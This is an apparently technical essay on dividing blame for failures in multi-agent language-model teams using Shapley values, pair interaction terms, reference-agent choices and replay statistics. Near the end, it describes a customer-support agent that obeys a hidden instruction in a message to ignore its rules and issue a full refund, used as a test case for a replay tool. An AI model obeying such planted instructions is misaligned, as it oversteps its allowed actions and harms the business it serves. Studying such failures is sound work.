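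The Shapley-Taylor index also depends on the direction of counting. If S stands for the swapped agents, the pair term of the researcher and the analyst rises from 0.50 to 0.60, while the other two indices still give 0.55. Dividends also depend on the direction, and this pair's dividend is 0.40 when counted from the reference team and 0.70 when counted from the deployed team.

For three agents, the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap always agree on the pairs, but in larger teams the indices can disagree even about the sign. Tsai and colleagues consider eleven people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and friction subtracts 0.1 for each pair in the group. We might expect a pair term near −0.1, and Faith-Shap gives −0.091, but the Shapley interaction index gives 0 and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1. Because one person can't do the task alone, the first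 pair looks very valuable, and the latter two indices give that pair enough weight to cancel or outweigh the friction everywhere else.

A developer with three agents can list all seven dividends and doesn't need to choose an index. For a larger team, the Shapley interaction index is a reasonable way to find pairs worth examining, if the developer then checks how much each pair's joint effect depends on which other agents are included.

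### Interactions in measured systems

Few studies test every combination, and the most complete one concerns parts of a single agent. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with all 32 combinations of five common additions to a language-model agent: a planning instruction, tools, a working memory, structured reasoning, and a prompt to reflect after each step. Each combination answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires facts from several documents. The score measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, so a positive pair term here means two components help each other.

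Tools alone scored 0.284, while all five components together scored 0.210. Over ten random seeds, tools alone averaged 0.233 and all five components averaged 0.177. Tools had a Shapley value of 0.177. Planning had a Shapley value of −0.029, so adding it lowered the score on average.

Liu prints all 32 scores, so the Shapley interaction index can be computed. For tools and structured reasoning, it is almost exactly zero. Yet their joint effect is −0.119 when the agent has no other component and +0.073 when it has all the others. An index near zero can therefore be the average of large effects with opposite signs. With only 100 questions and one seed, however, chance may account for part of the difference.

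Liu estimates pair effects with a regression, which gives +0.031 for structured reasoning and reflection and −0.019 for tools and memory. These values match the average joint effect when every combination of the other components counts equally. Shapley weights give more weight to the smallest and largest combinations, and the same scores then yield +0.019 and −0.038. The signs stay the same, but the effect for tools and memory becomes the larger of the two in magnitude.

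The regression also gives a reason for caution about pair terms in general. A model with only the five single effects explained 91.6% of the variation in the scores, and adding all ten pairs raised this to 93.7%. But when Liu left out one combination at a time and predicted its score, the model without pairs did better, at 87.2% against 74.8%. Liu concludes that the components' effects are mostly additive. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because tools alone account for about 86% of the variation in the printed scores, which leaves little for any interaction to explain. The agent could hardly do without the tool component. As Liu acknowledges, removing it also removed the instructions for submitting a final answer.

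The largest interaction Liu reports involves three components. Structured reasoning and reflection each lowered the score when added to tools alone, but the agent with all three scored almost as high as the agent with only tools. The three-way dividend was 0.175, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.352, and Liu calls it exploratory. It was close to zero on a set of maths problems. The effect on HotpotQA may also be smaller than reported, because the joint effect of structured reasoning and reflection when tools are present is 0.126 in the single-seed scores but 0.045 in the ten-seed averages.

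Wu and Yang (2026) computed the index for actual pairs of agents in *Det-MASO*. Their agents were five small neural networks that rank stocks, not language models. Each network specialised in one kind of market, and a scheduler mixed their rankings. Wu and Yang removed an agent by dropping its ranking and scaling up the weights of the rest. They scored all 32 combinations by how well the mixed ranking matched later returns. The strongest positive interaction was between the network for calm rising markets and the one for crashes, which Wu and Yang interpret as a sign that the two complement each other.

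They don't report how large this interaction was. They also set the score of an empty team to zero, which pushes pair terms down. If two networks are equally good and their rankings are unrelated, mixing them equally raises the correlation with returns by a factor of about 1.4, but it would have to double for their effects to be additive. Even two useful, complementary predictors can therefore have a negative pair term. This makes a positive one interesting, but we can't compare the pairs without the other values. All the scores come from one stretch of market history.

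Some tests of attribution methods contain no interactions between agents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a medical workflow in which three agents solve separate subproblems and the system then combines their outputs. The experiment checks whether a new method agrees with the classical Shapley values when the agents' contributions don't affect each other. In such a workflow, all pair terms are zero and each agent's Shapley value equals the effect it has on its own. Agreement is a useful basic check, but it doesn't show how the method would handle a coupling fault.

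The two-agent games of Sun and colleagues come closest to the failure game. They used 32 kinds of puzzle, gave each agent half of the information, and ran each puzzle 50 times for every team. In three of the pairings, GPT-4.1-nano worked with a much stronger model. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first agent and nano the second, the pair scored 0.731 out of 1. The single-agent scores were 0.869 for Sonnet and 0.352 for nano, and an empty team's score was set to zero. These scores give Shapley values of 0.624 for Sonnet and 0.107 for nano.

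Sun and colleagues don't report pair terms, but their results imply a pair term of −0.49 for this team and between −0.43 and −0.58 for all six arrangements of the three pairings. Poor cooperation explains only part of this, because the two single-agent scores add up to 1.22 and no team can score more than 1. Even a flawless team would therefore have a pair term of −0.22.

It is also unclear what the single scores measure. The main text describes them as the scores of two copies of the same model working together, but the appendix describes them as the scores of one model with the whole puzzle. The main text's description seems more likely to be right, because Sun and colleagues chose puzzles that one model should usually solve, so one model with the whole puzzle should score far above 0.352.

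If so, the same data contain a complete failure game. Let nano be the deployed agent in both positions and Sonnet the reference, and let f be the average score lost. Then f is 0.131 with two Sonnets, about 0.27 with one nano in either position, and 0.648 with two. The pair term is +0.24, so two copies of nano together lose considerably more than the sum of their separate effects, and one strong partner prevents much of the loss. With the same two deployed agents, the pair term is 0.18 when GPT-5 is the reference and 0.29 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro is.

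## What should each agent be swapped for?

In the puzzle games, the pair term for the two GPT-4.1-nano copies varied somewhat depending on which stronger model served as the reference. The choice of reference can have a much larger effect, shifting all the blame for a failure from one agent to another or turning a coupling fault into a single agent's fault.

### One misread date, four divisions

Suppose a planner passes a delivery date to a coder. The deployed planner writes the day first, so 3 April 2026 becomes 03/04/2026. The deployed coder reads the month first and schedules the delivery for 4 March. Every task contains a date like this, so the deployed team always fails. How the failure divides depends on the date formats of the reference agents:

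| Reference planner writes | Reference coder reads | f(none) | f(planner) | f(coder) | f(both) | Planner's share | Coder's share | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the month as a word | any format correctly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| month first | month first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| day first | day first | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| month first | day first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

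In the first row, swapping in either reference agent prevents the misunderstanding, so this is a coupling fault. In the second row, the reference coder reads dates as the deployed coder does, so swapping the coder changes nothing and the planner gets the whole failure. In the third row, swapping the planner changes nothing, so the coder gets the whole failure.

In the fourth row, a developer repairs each agent separately to match the other's current format. Either repair works alone, but applying both makes the agents swap formats, so they still don't match. The all-reference team therefore fails as often as the deployed one, which leaves no difference in failure rate to divide, and both shares are zero. The pair term is +2, its largest possible value.

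The same thing can happen in the team of planner, coder and tester. We supposed that the deployed planner leaves out the required output format, which the reference coder looks up and the deployed coder guesses. If the reference coder also guessed, the team's failure rate with the deployed planner and the reference coder would rise from 0.10 to 0.60 without the deployed tester and from 0.15 to 0.65 with it. The failure rates of the other six coalitions would stay the same.

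| Reference coder | Planner | Coder | Tester | Planner-coder pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| looks up the format | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.50 |
| guesses the format | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0 |

The planner's share doubles and the interaction disappears, although the deployed team still fails in the same 80% of runs. The second set of numbers is correct for a developer whose only replacement is a coder that guesses, because swapping in that coder would lower the failure rate only to 65%.

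### Removing the agent

Removing an agent tests whether the team does better with it than without it. Classical cooperative game theory uses this comparison, with some players joining a coalition and the rest staying away. A team with no agents always fails, so f(∅) = 1, and f(N) − f(∅) can't be positive. For the coding team it would be 0.80 − 1 = −0.20, so the shares would divide up the 20% of runs that succeed. A planner that often misleads the coder can get a negative share of the failure, because a poor plan may still be better than none.

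Lu and colleagues' measurements show this. They tested teams on four benchmarks: PlanCraft (the Minecraft-like planning tasks), WorkBench (office work), BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). Each team had four or five workers, all running GPT-5.4, in one of four layouts. In the independent layout, the workers never communicate. In the decentralized layout, they share their findings. The centralized layout adds an orchestrator, which assigns subtasks, sends instructions and writes the final answer. The hybrid layout has an orchestrator and also lets the workers share findings.

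Lu and colleagues computed Shapley values for every team under four kinds of swap: removing agents, having a language model imagine the removal, replacing an agent's model with GPT-OSS-120B, and giving the agent an improved prompt. When agents were actually removed, only 7 of the 80 values were a positive share of the failure, and none exceeded 0.017.

Yet removing one agent often did no harm. When Lu and colleagues removed the agent that leave-one-out ranked as the best candidate for removal, success stayed level or rose in 12 of the 16 combinations of benchmark and layout, by up to 8 percentage points. An agent can lower the full team's success but raise that of a team of two, and its Shapley value averages over both cases.

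Removal also gives great weight to agents that the others can't work without. In every centralized and hybrid team, the orchestrator had the most negative removal value, between −0.16 and −0.34. When Lu and colleagues replaced only its model, its value was generally between −0.04 and +0.03. On LiveCodeBench, only the coder can edit the program, so teams without a coder never succeed. The coder's removal value was about −0.63 in the two layouts without an orchestrator.

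To measure how concentrated the values are, Lu and colleagues used normalized entropy,

H = −(1/log n) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the absolute value of agent i's Shapley value divided by the sum of all the absolute values. H is 1 when all agents have values of equal size and 0 when one agent has everything. In each cell below, the first number is for removal and the second for model replacement:

| Benchmark | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
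|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.93 | 0.60 / 0.82 |
| WorkBench | 0.98 / 0.82 | 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.93 | 0.67 / 0.94 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.91 | 0.63 / 0.83 | 0.58 / 0.90 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.11 / 0.32 | 0.15 / 0.63 | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.48 / 0.66 |

In teams with an orchestrator, removing agents gave more concentrated values than replacing their models in all eight comparisons. Replacement gave the more concentrated values in five of the eight comparisons without an orchestrator, so the contrast depends on the team's layout. The entropy also ignores how large the values are. Their median size under replacement was 0.012, or about one task in a hundred, and random variation between runs could make such small values look evenly spread.

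When agents are removed, part of the orchestrator's weight comes from how experimenters score a team that can't run. They commonly give it a success score of zero, as Lu and colleagues do when no worker or orchestrator remains. Lu and colleagues point out that this scoring can mix up an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running.

An orchestrator that only forwards messages to two workers can get as much credit as both workers combined. Suppose each worker adds 0.3 to the success rate when the orchestrator is present, and nothing runs when it is removed. The Shapley value splits each 0.3 equally between the orchestrator and that worker, so the orchestrator gets 0.3 and each worker gets 0.15. The orchestrator would still get half the credit if ten workers produced the same total. If its model were instead swapped for another that forwards messages equally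 well, its value would be zero, because the team needs an orchestrator but not that particular model. A developer who already knows this can keep the orchestrator in every coalition and compute shares only for the workers.

### Another model in the same role

Replacing only an agent's model leaves its role, prompt and tools in place, so every team that mixes original and replacement models can at least run. The agent's share of the failure then measures how much the outcome depends on which of the two models it uses.

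CapaBench is an early version of this swap. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first use of Shapley values to evaluate language-model agents. Its players are four parts of a single agent: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Each part runs on either Llama3-8b-instruct, the default, or the model under test, and CapaBench tries all 16 combinations. Yang and colleagues chose Llama because it is open and cheap to run, and because its moderate success rate leaves room for a better model to improve on it.

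A fixed default is useful for comparing many test models with each other, but less useful for explaining a failure. If the deployed model is stronger than the reference, f(N) − f(∅) is usually negative, as it was under removal. The shares then divide the deployed model's advantage over a model that the developer would never go back to.

We can find out which role most needs an upgrade, a more practical question, by using a stronger agent as the reference. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which a planner writes the steps and an executor carries them out with tools. On FinanceBench, which asks questions about financial documents, a team with the small Qwen3.5-4B in both roles answered 28.7% correctly. Replacing only the executor with the larger Qwen3.5-27B raised the score to 60.0%, while replacing only the planner lowered it to 20.0%.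 With the larger model in both roles, the team scored 57.3%.

If the small models are the deployed agents, the executor's share of the failure is 0.343 and the planner's is −0.057. The planner's share is negative because the larger planner did worse than the smaller one with either executor. A generally stronger reference may therefore be worse in a particular role, so the developer should test the reference team before calling it an improvement.

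The choice of substitute also matters. Lu and colleagues tested five replacement models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, in PlanCraft teams that ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. After three replacements, teams with Llama-3.1-8B still performed about as well as the original, while teams with Qwen3 models of 8, 14 or 32 billion parameters had lost 5 to 6 percentage points. The ranking of the agents also changed with the substitute, mostly among the less important ones. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent.

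### A better prompt

If the reference agent uses the same model with a better prompt, the swap shows how much of the failure new instructions could prevent. Lu and colleagues had an optimizer rewrite the prompts of all agents in a team, using 100 tasks that they left out of the evaluation. This was the only swap that helped in most cases, with positive values in 61%.

The agents with the most to gain often weren't the ones whose removal did the most damage. The team can't do without the LiveCodeBench coder, for example, but that agent gained only 0.02 to 0.03 because there was little to improve in its prompt.

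### A correct output from outside

The developer can also replace an agent's output with a correct one, such as a plan written by a person. If the team then succeeds, the agent's plan was at fault. If it still fails, another agent or the task itself must be involved. The result doesn't depend on how good a replacement model is.

Swapping an agent's output for a correct one is easiest when the agent acts early. A tester acts later, and the right test report depends on the program the coder wrote in that replay, so nobody can prepare it in advance.

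Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) use a similar method in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, but they substitute safe actions rather than correct ones. They looked for the causes of price instability, market crashes and polarization in simulated economies, stock markets and social networks populated by language-model agents. Their players are individual actions, and they add up the values of each agent's actions. Experts defined one safe action for each setting. In the economy, the agent works and consumes at a fixed proportion of 0.8. In the market, it holds its current investments. In the social network, it neither posts nor reacts.

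The choice of replacement determines which behaviour can count as a cause. If the safe replacement action is to hold, a trader that only holds gets a share of zero because the swap changes nothing, even if it could have stopped a crash by buying. A developer who cares about failures to act needs a replacement that would act in that situation, for example by buying.

### A fresh draw from the same agent

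For a single agent that acts over many steps, *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) compares each action with a new draw from the same agent. This measures whether the action mattered relative to what the agent typically does, so it can find an unlucky output but not a consistent fault. If the planner in the date example always writes the day first, a new draw will do so too, and the planner's share will be zero.

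### An agent that meets a stated standard

A standard of care describes what a competent agent in the role must do. It might require a coder to ask whenever a date is ambiguous. If the reference agent follows this standard, the deployed agent's share measures how much competent work in that role would have helped prevent the failure. If the deployed agent already meets the standard, its share is close to zero, even if a much stronger model would have succeeded.

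In the date example, a standard gives the developer a reason to choose one row of the table. If the team's specification requires month-first dates, the second row applies and the planner is at fault. If it requires the coder to handle any format and the planner to spell out the month, both agents broke a rule and the first row applies. Building a reference agent that follows the standard is the hard part. A language model with the standard in its prompt may not follow it, so the developer has to check the model's behaviour before using it as the reference.

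Another approach considers everything an agent could have done. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) fixes the behaviour of some of the agents and examines whether the failure is still avoidable. An agent bears responsibility if fixing its behaviour too turns an avoidable failure into a certain one. If we fix the coder as month-first, the planner could still avoid the misreading by using month-first as well, but fixing the planner as day-first makes the misreading certain. The same is true if we fix the planner first and then the coder, so both agents bear responsibility, whichever format is more common.

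### Teams that nobody deployed

A reference agent that works well in its own team may fail alongside the deployed agents. In a team of two, this risk affects the division directly, because subtracting one Shapley value from the other gives

φ₁ − φ₂ = f({1}) − f({2}).

The deployed team and the all-reference team determine how much failure there is to divide. Which agent gets more of it depends only on the two mixed teams, neither of which has ever been deployed.

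On SWEBench-Lite, where teams fix faults in real software projects, Jiang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 66.4% of the tasks as both planner and executor, and GLM-5.1 solved 68.0% in both roles. The team solved 65.8% when GLM planned and Claude executed, but only 32.0% when Claude planned and GLM executed. The low score must come from the combination, because Claude's plans worked when Claude executed them, and GLM could carry out its own plans and reached 72.0% with plans from the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

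Suppose Claude is the deployed model in both roles and GLM is the reference:

| Deployed agents (all others are reference versions) | Failure rate f(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.320 |
| planner | 0.680 |
| executor | 0.342 |
| both | 0.336 |

The deployed team's failure rate is only 0.016 higher than the reference team's. The planner's share of that difference is +0.177, the executor's is −0.161, and the pair term is −0.366. Despite the planner's positive share, swapping only the planner would raise the failure rate slightly, from 0.336 to 0.342. Almost all of the planner's share comes from a mismatch that appears only when GLM replaces Claude as the executor. Someone who saw only the shares and the pair term could wrongly conclude that the Claude planner is poor and that the Claude executor makes up for it.

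We can look for such cases by comparing each mixed team with the two unmixed ones. If a mixed team fails much more often than both, as it does here, the swap has probably created a new problem. This check would miss the problem with month-first references, where the mixed team of the deployed planner and the reference coder always fails, but so does the deployed team.

Improved prompts carry a similar risk. Lu and colleagues optimized all of a team's prompts together, so one agent's new prompt may rely on another's, and a mixed team has only some of the new prompts. In their simulations, Tang and colleagues replay the remaining actions unchanged, so a trader's purchase is repeated even if the orders that led to it are gone.

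One remedy is to choose reference agents that fit their teammates. In the date example, the developer could use a day-first reference coder with the deployed planner and a month-first reference planner with the deployed coder. Neither mixed team then fails, so each agent gets 0.5 and the pair term is +1, as in the first row of the table.

However, the reference coder now changes when the deployed planner enters the team, so the planner may be blamed for failures the reference coder causes. Suppose a planner writes flawless plans in an unusual format, and the only reference coder that can read the format fails in 20% of runs, while the usual one fails in 10%. Adding the planner appears to raise the failure rate by 10 percentage points, even though its plans are flawless. Fixed references avoid this error but allow the mismatches. A practical compromise is to keep one reference per agent, use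 the same message format throughout, and check that each reference works with the deployed teammates before starting the replays.

### The same problem in feature attribution

Researchers who explain the predictions of machine-learning models have debated the choice of substitute for years. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and we want to know how much the applicant's income, age and years of employment each contributed. The players are the features, and a coalition keeps some of the applicant's values. The model needs a value for every feature, so we have to replace the rest. We could use averages or copy the values from a random applicant, but either method can produce an impossible person, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. We could also draw the values only from applicants who resemble this one on the features we kept.

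*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows that these choices can give very different results even though all use the Shapley formula. Shapley's uniqueness proof doesn't determine which game to use. The paper also shows that drawing from similar applicants can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, because the feature is correlated with one it uses. The flawless planner above gets its share in much the same way, since its entry also changes the coder.

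*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) classifies more than two dozen explanation methods by how they remove a feature, which output they explain, and how they summarize the effects. Lu and colleagues build on this work by describing an agent's share in terms of the kind of swap, the outcome measure, and the weight given to each coalition.

A mixed team can actually do the task, so its failure rate is a real measurement of that team, whereas a model's prediction for an impossible applicant may be meaningless because the model never learned from such people. The only doubt is whether the mixed team's failures should count against the deployed agents.

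### Is the reference simply part of the question?

Lu and colleagues conclude that an agent has no single importance, and that each kind of swap answers a different question. On this view, shares depend on the reference just as a drug's measured benefit depends on whether the control group took a placebo or an older drug, and neither dependence is a defect.

If this is right, ranking agents by the effect of improved prompts should identify better targets for prompt improvement than ranking them by the effect of removal. Lu and colleagues tested this by improving the prompt of only the top-ranked agent. Teams averaged 44.2% success when the ranking was based on removal, compared with 48.0% (leave-one-out) and 49.1% (Shapley values) when it was based on the new prompts. The difference was largest on WorkBench, where success rose by 11 percentage points instead of 4, and it was smaller and less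 consistent on BrowseComp-Plus. The prompt-based ranking had an advantage because it came from trying those same prompts, though on different tasks, and this is a good reason to use it when a developer has a specific repair in mind.

Without a specific repair in mind, the developer can check whether the conclusion holds for several references. Jiang and colleagues did this with three kinds of upgrade: a larger model of the same open family, a better commercial model, and a mixture of the two. These are the shares in percentage points, with the planner first and the executor second:

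| Benchmark | Open models | Commercial models | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench (clinical records) | 29.0 / 3.0 | 11.7 / 5.0 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| FinanceBench | −5.7 / 34.3 | 0.0 / 6.0 | 6.7 / 9.4 |
| MCP-Atlas (general tool use) | −1.5 / 12.6 | 1.4 / 2.5 | 2.0 / 5.9 |

The role with the larger share stays the same in each row, apart from one tie, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck doesn't depend on the kind of upgrade. The sizes of the shares vary much more than their order. Some gaps are also too small to support a conclusion. On MCP-Atlas, for example, the two commercial mixed teams scored 69.9% and 71.1%, and each score is uncertain by two to three points. A developer could rely on these results to decide which role to upgrade first, but not to say what fraction of the failure belongs to it.

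Naming the reference also doesn't fully explain what a Shapley value measures. When Claude is deployed and GLM is the reference, the planner's share of 0.177 is the average improvement from replacing the planner with GLM if the developer replaces both agents one after the other in random order. Replacing only the planner would make the result worse by 0.006, which is the leave-one-out value. Few developers would upgrade a team in random order, and one who knew about the mismatch would certainly avoid starting with the executor.

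The reply is weakest when people disagree about which reference to use. Suppose one company supplied the day-first planner and another the month-first coder. The first company can choose day-first references and the second month-first ones, and each will calculate that its own agent had no share in the failure. Both companies have stated their question and calculated correctly. If their contract specifies a date format, they have a reason to prefer one reference. If it doesn't, they can still agree on the failure rates of the teams they ran, but they can't use those rates to decide which reference to use.

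## What if the same team gives a different result each time?

The failure rates that both companies could accept are only estimates. The deployed coding team fails in 80% of its runs, so it succeeds in one run out of five without any changes. If a developer swaps an agent and the task then succeeds, the team might have succeeded without the swap.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws the next one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. In an example from *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), the most likely of four tokens has a probability of 64% at temperature 1 and 87% at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

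Small differences in wording can decide whether a task succeeds. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, had coding agents repair 500 software faults, ten times under each setting. One agent solved 34% of the tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts, it solved 53% of them at least once but only 16% every time, so it solved more than a third of the tasks in some attempts and failed them in others.

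Setting the temperature to zero delayed the first difference between two runs but didn't remove the variation. For one agent, the first difference moved from about the fifth token to about the 56th. In one case, two runs at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens, and then one continued with a plan to search for a piece of code and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run put its repair in the wrong place and failed, while the other succeeded. If the developer had replaced an agent between these two runs, the replacement would have seemed to fix the failure.

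In a 2025 article that Willison (2025) quotes, Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this remaining variation to server load. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with the load. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different result. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one ranks higher, and the model then continues from a different text.

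Engineers can prevent this, but doing so slows the system. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company's modified routines gave identical output in 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B, with a slowdown of about 61.5%, and the developers of the serving program SGLang reduced the slowdown to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needed such processing could cut a whole batch's throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) describes a newer method that pads the calculations to a fixed shape, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than the modified routines. Controlling the batch isn't always enough. According to *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), even when requests are sent one at a time, the answers can depend on whether the server has kept its earlier work on the opening of the prompt. *Vosti* (2026) argues that determinism has to cover the calculation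 routines, the scheduler and this stored work together.

Even if replays at temperature zero were perfectly repeatable, they would not measure the failure rate the developer needs. Each coalition would produce only one success or failure per task, and the team may behave differently from the deployed one. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero.

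Other variation comes from outside the model. A web page changes, a database gets a new row, or a tool times out, and no model setting can prevent this, as Hydari and Iqbal point out. Restoring the starting state and mocking the tools removes much of this variation. If a language model scores the runs, it adds variation too. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had a judge model score the same finished runs three times, and the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.95 percentage points. Repeating the runs themselves gave 0.7 to 1.2 points. These figures are rough because each comes from only three repeats, but the judge's inconsistency was clearly not negligible.

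A hosted model can also change during the experiment. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of an agent program and a model 52 times each on one task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The typical spread between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. They could not tell which version of a model the provider was serving, so their figures include the effects of any model changes during the experiment. A developer should therefore mix runs of different coalitions in random order instead of finishing one coalition before starting the next. Otherwise, a temporary problem at the provider could be mistaken for the effect of a swap.

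### What one successful replay shows

Suppose the developer swaps the coding team's tester for a reference tester, replays the failed task once and gets a working program. If the team succeeds 30% of the time with the reference tester and 20% with the original, that success is only 1.5 times as likely with the swap, which is weak evidence that the tester mattered.

The problem gets worse when the developer tries swapping several agents. If three swaps have no effect and each gets one replay, the chance that at least one appears to fix the task is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The developer might also wrongly clear the planner after a single failed replay. Swapping the planner lowers the failure rate from 0.80 to 0.30, so three in ten replays would still fail.

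Three successes in three replays would be much better evidence, since the unchanged team manages that less than 1% of the time. The comparison should be with replays of the unchanged team, not with the original failure. Compared with the original failure, swapping the tester seems to rescue 30% of runs, but rerunning the unchanged team would rescue 20%.

### Error bars for the coding team

If a coalition's true failure rate is f and the developer runs it m times independently, the observed rate has variance f(1 − f)/m. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of these rates, so its variance is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight.

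In the planner's Shapley value, four coalitions have a weight of 1/3: the all-reference team, the planner alone, the coder and tester together, and the full deployed team. The other four have a weight of 1/6. With 20 replays of each coalition, the variance is

[ 1/9 × (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.21 + 0.16) + 1/36 × (0.16 + 0.21 + 0.1275 + 0.1275) ] / 20 = 0.0039.

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.06. In a pair term for a three-agent team, each of the eight coalitions has a weight of +1/2 or −1/2. The eight values of f(1 − f) sum to 1.175, so the variance is 1/4 × 1.175 / 20 = 0.0147. The standard error is therefore about 0.12 for every pair.

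| | True value | Standard error (20 replays per coalition) | Value divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| planner | 0.25 | 0.063 | 4.0 |
| coder | 0.375 | 0.062 | 6.0 |
| tester | 0.075 | 0.064 | 1.2 |
| planner-coder pair | 0.50 | 0.121 | 4.1 |
| planner-tester pair | 0 | 0.121 | 0 |
| coder-tester pair | 0.05 | 0.121 | 0.4 |

Twenty replays are enough to find the coupling between the planner and the coder, but not to show that the tester has any share of the failure. They are also too few to show that the coder's share is larger than the planner's, because the difference of 0.125 has a standard error of 0.086.

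The coder-tester term, whose true value is 0.05, is too small to estimate reliably with this many replays, and its estimate would be negative about a third of the time. If a developer reported it only when it was at least two standard errors from zero, the reported number would have to be at least 0.24 in size, nearly five times the true value. For 0.05 to equal two standard errors, the developer would need about 4 × 0.294 / 0.05² = 470 replays of each coalition, or 3,760 in all. Even then, the estimate would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true value must be about 2.8 standard errors, which takes about 920 replays per coalition.

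These formulas can understate uncertainty when samples are small. A coalition that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of never failing in 20 replays. Its observed failure rate f would then be zero, so f(1 − f) would be zero too, and the developer would record no uncertainty for it. The developer can avoid this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each coalition's results before computing its variance. The replays must also be independent, which they are not if a provider's outage spoils ten of them in a row.

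### Why pair terms are noisier

The planner-coder term is the difference between the planner's effect with the deployed coder and its effect with the reference coder. Each effect is measured on only half of the replays, so its error is about 1.4 times that of an effect measured on all of them. Subtracting one from the other multiplies the error by 1.4 again, for a total factor of about two. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) derives this factor of two for any balanced experiment in which the effect is a plain average. In the coding team the factor is 1.94, because Shapley weights are not quite equal.

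The 16 in the title also depends on the interaction being half as large as the main effect. Its error is twice as large, so its ratio to the error is a quarter of the main effect's, and making up for that takes 4² = 16 times the data. But when the interaction is twice the main effect, both need the same amount of data. The planner has a Shapley value of 0.25 and a pair term of 0.50, and in the table both are about four standard errors from zero. A developer looking for strong coupling faults therefore doesn't need much extra data. The pair terms that need much more data are the small ones, which are also less likely to be worth a repair.

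### Resampling a step in Causal Agent Replay

Shah built replay software that measures this randomness. The software can force an agent's action at a chosen step, replace a tool's output, edit the conversation or switch the model. It can also have the same model make the same decision again, so that only the random draw changes. Shah calls this resampling.

Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and refund the full price. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. To test a step, the software keeps all earlier steps fixed, resamples that step and lets the agent finish. It repeats this several times and calculates how often the bad outcome recurs, with a confidence interval.

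Suppose the agent would decide on the wrong refund in 40% of fresh attempts. Resampling that decision lowers the rate of wrong refunds from 100% to 40%, an effect of 60 percentage points. Resampling the harmless order lookup has the same effect, because the agent then makes the refund decision again.

Shah's point-of-commitment rule picks the latest step that still clearly changes the outcome, meaning that the confidence interval of its effect excludes zero. Once the agent has decided on the refund, rerunning the tool call almost always leads to the same refund, and rewriting the confirmation can't undo it, so the rule picks the decision.

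Which step the rule picks depends on how many replays the developer runs. If making the tool call again would cancel the refund in 5% of cases, 20 replays would usually be too few to detect the effect, and the rule would pick the decision. Running 1,000 replays would make the effect clear, and the rule would pick the tool call. Testing more steps also makes a false alarm more likely, and a single one at a late step would make the rule pick that step. Requiring a minimum effect size would make the rule more stable. Resampling also can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time.

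Shah tested the software on simulated runs whose causes were known. In a run of three steps where only the middle one mattered, the rule identified the middle step. In another, the outcome was bad only if two of the three steps both went wrong. The Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about 0 for the third. They summed to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91.

The exact total is 1 − q², where q is the probability that a step goes wrong when the software resamples it, so q was 0.3. The failure rate is then 0.09 with both steps resampled, 0.30 with either one kept and 1 with both kept. The exact Shapley values are therefore 0.455 each, close to the estimates. The agreement between the estimated and exact sums is weaker evidence than it looks if the software uses the same estimate of each intermediate failure rate to calculate the changes before and after it. These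 rates then cancel when the changes along an order are added up, and only the failure rates of the first and last coalitions affect the sum.

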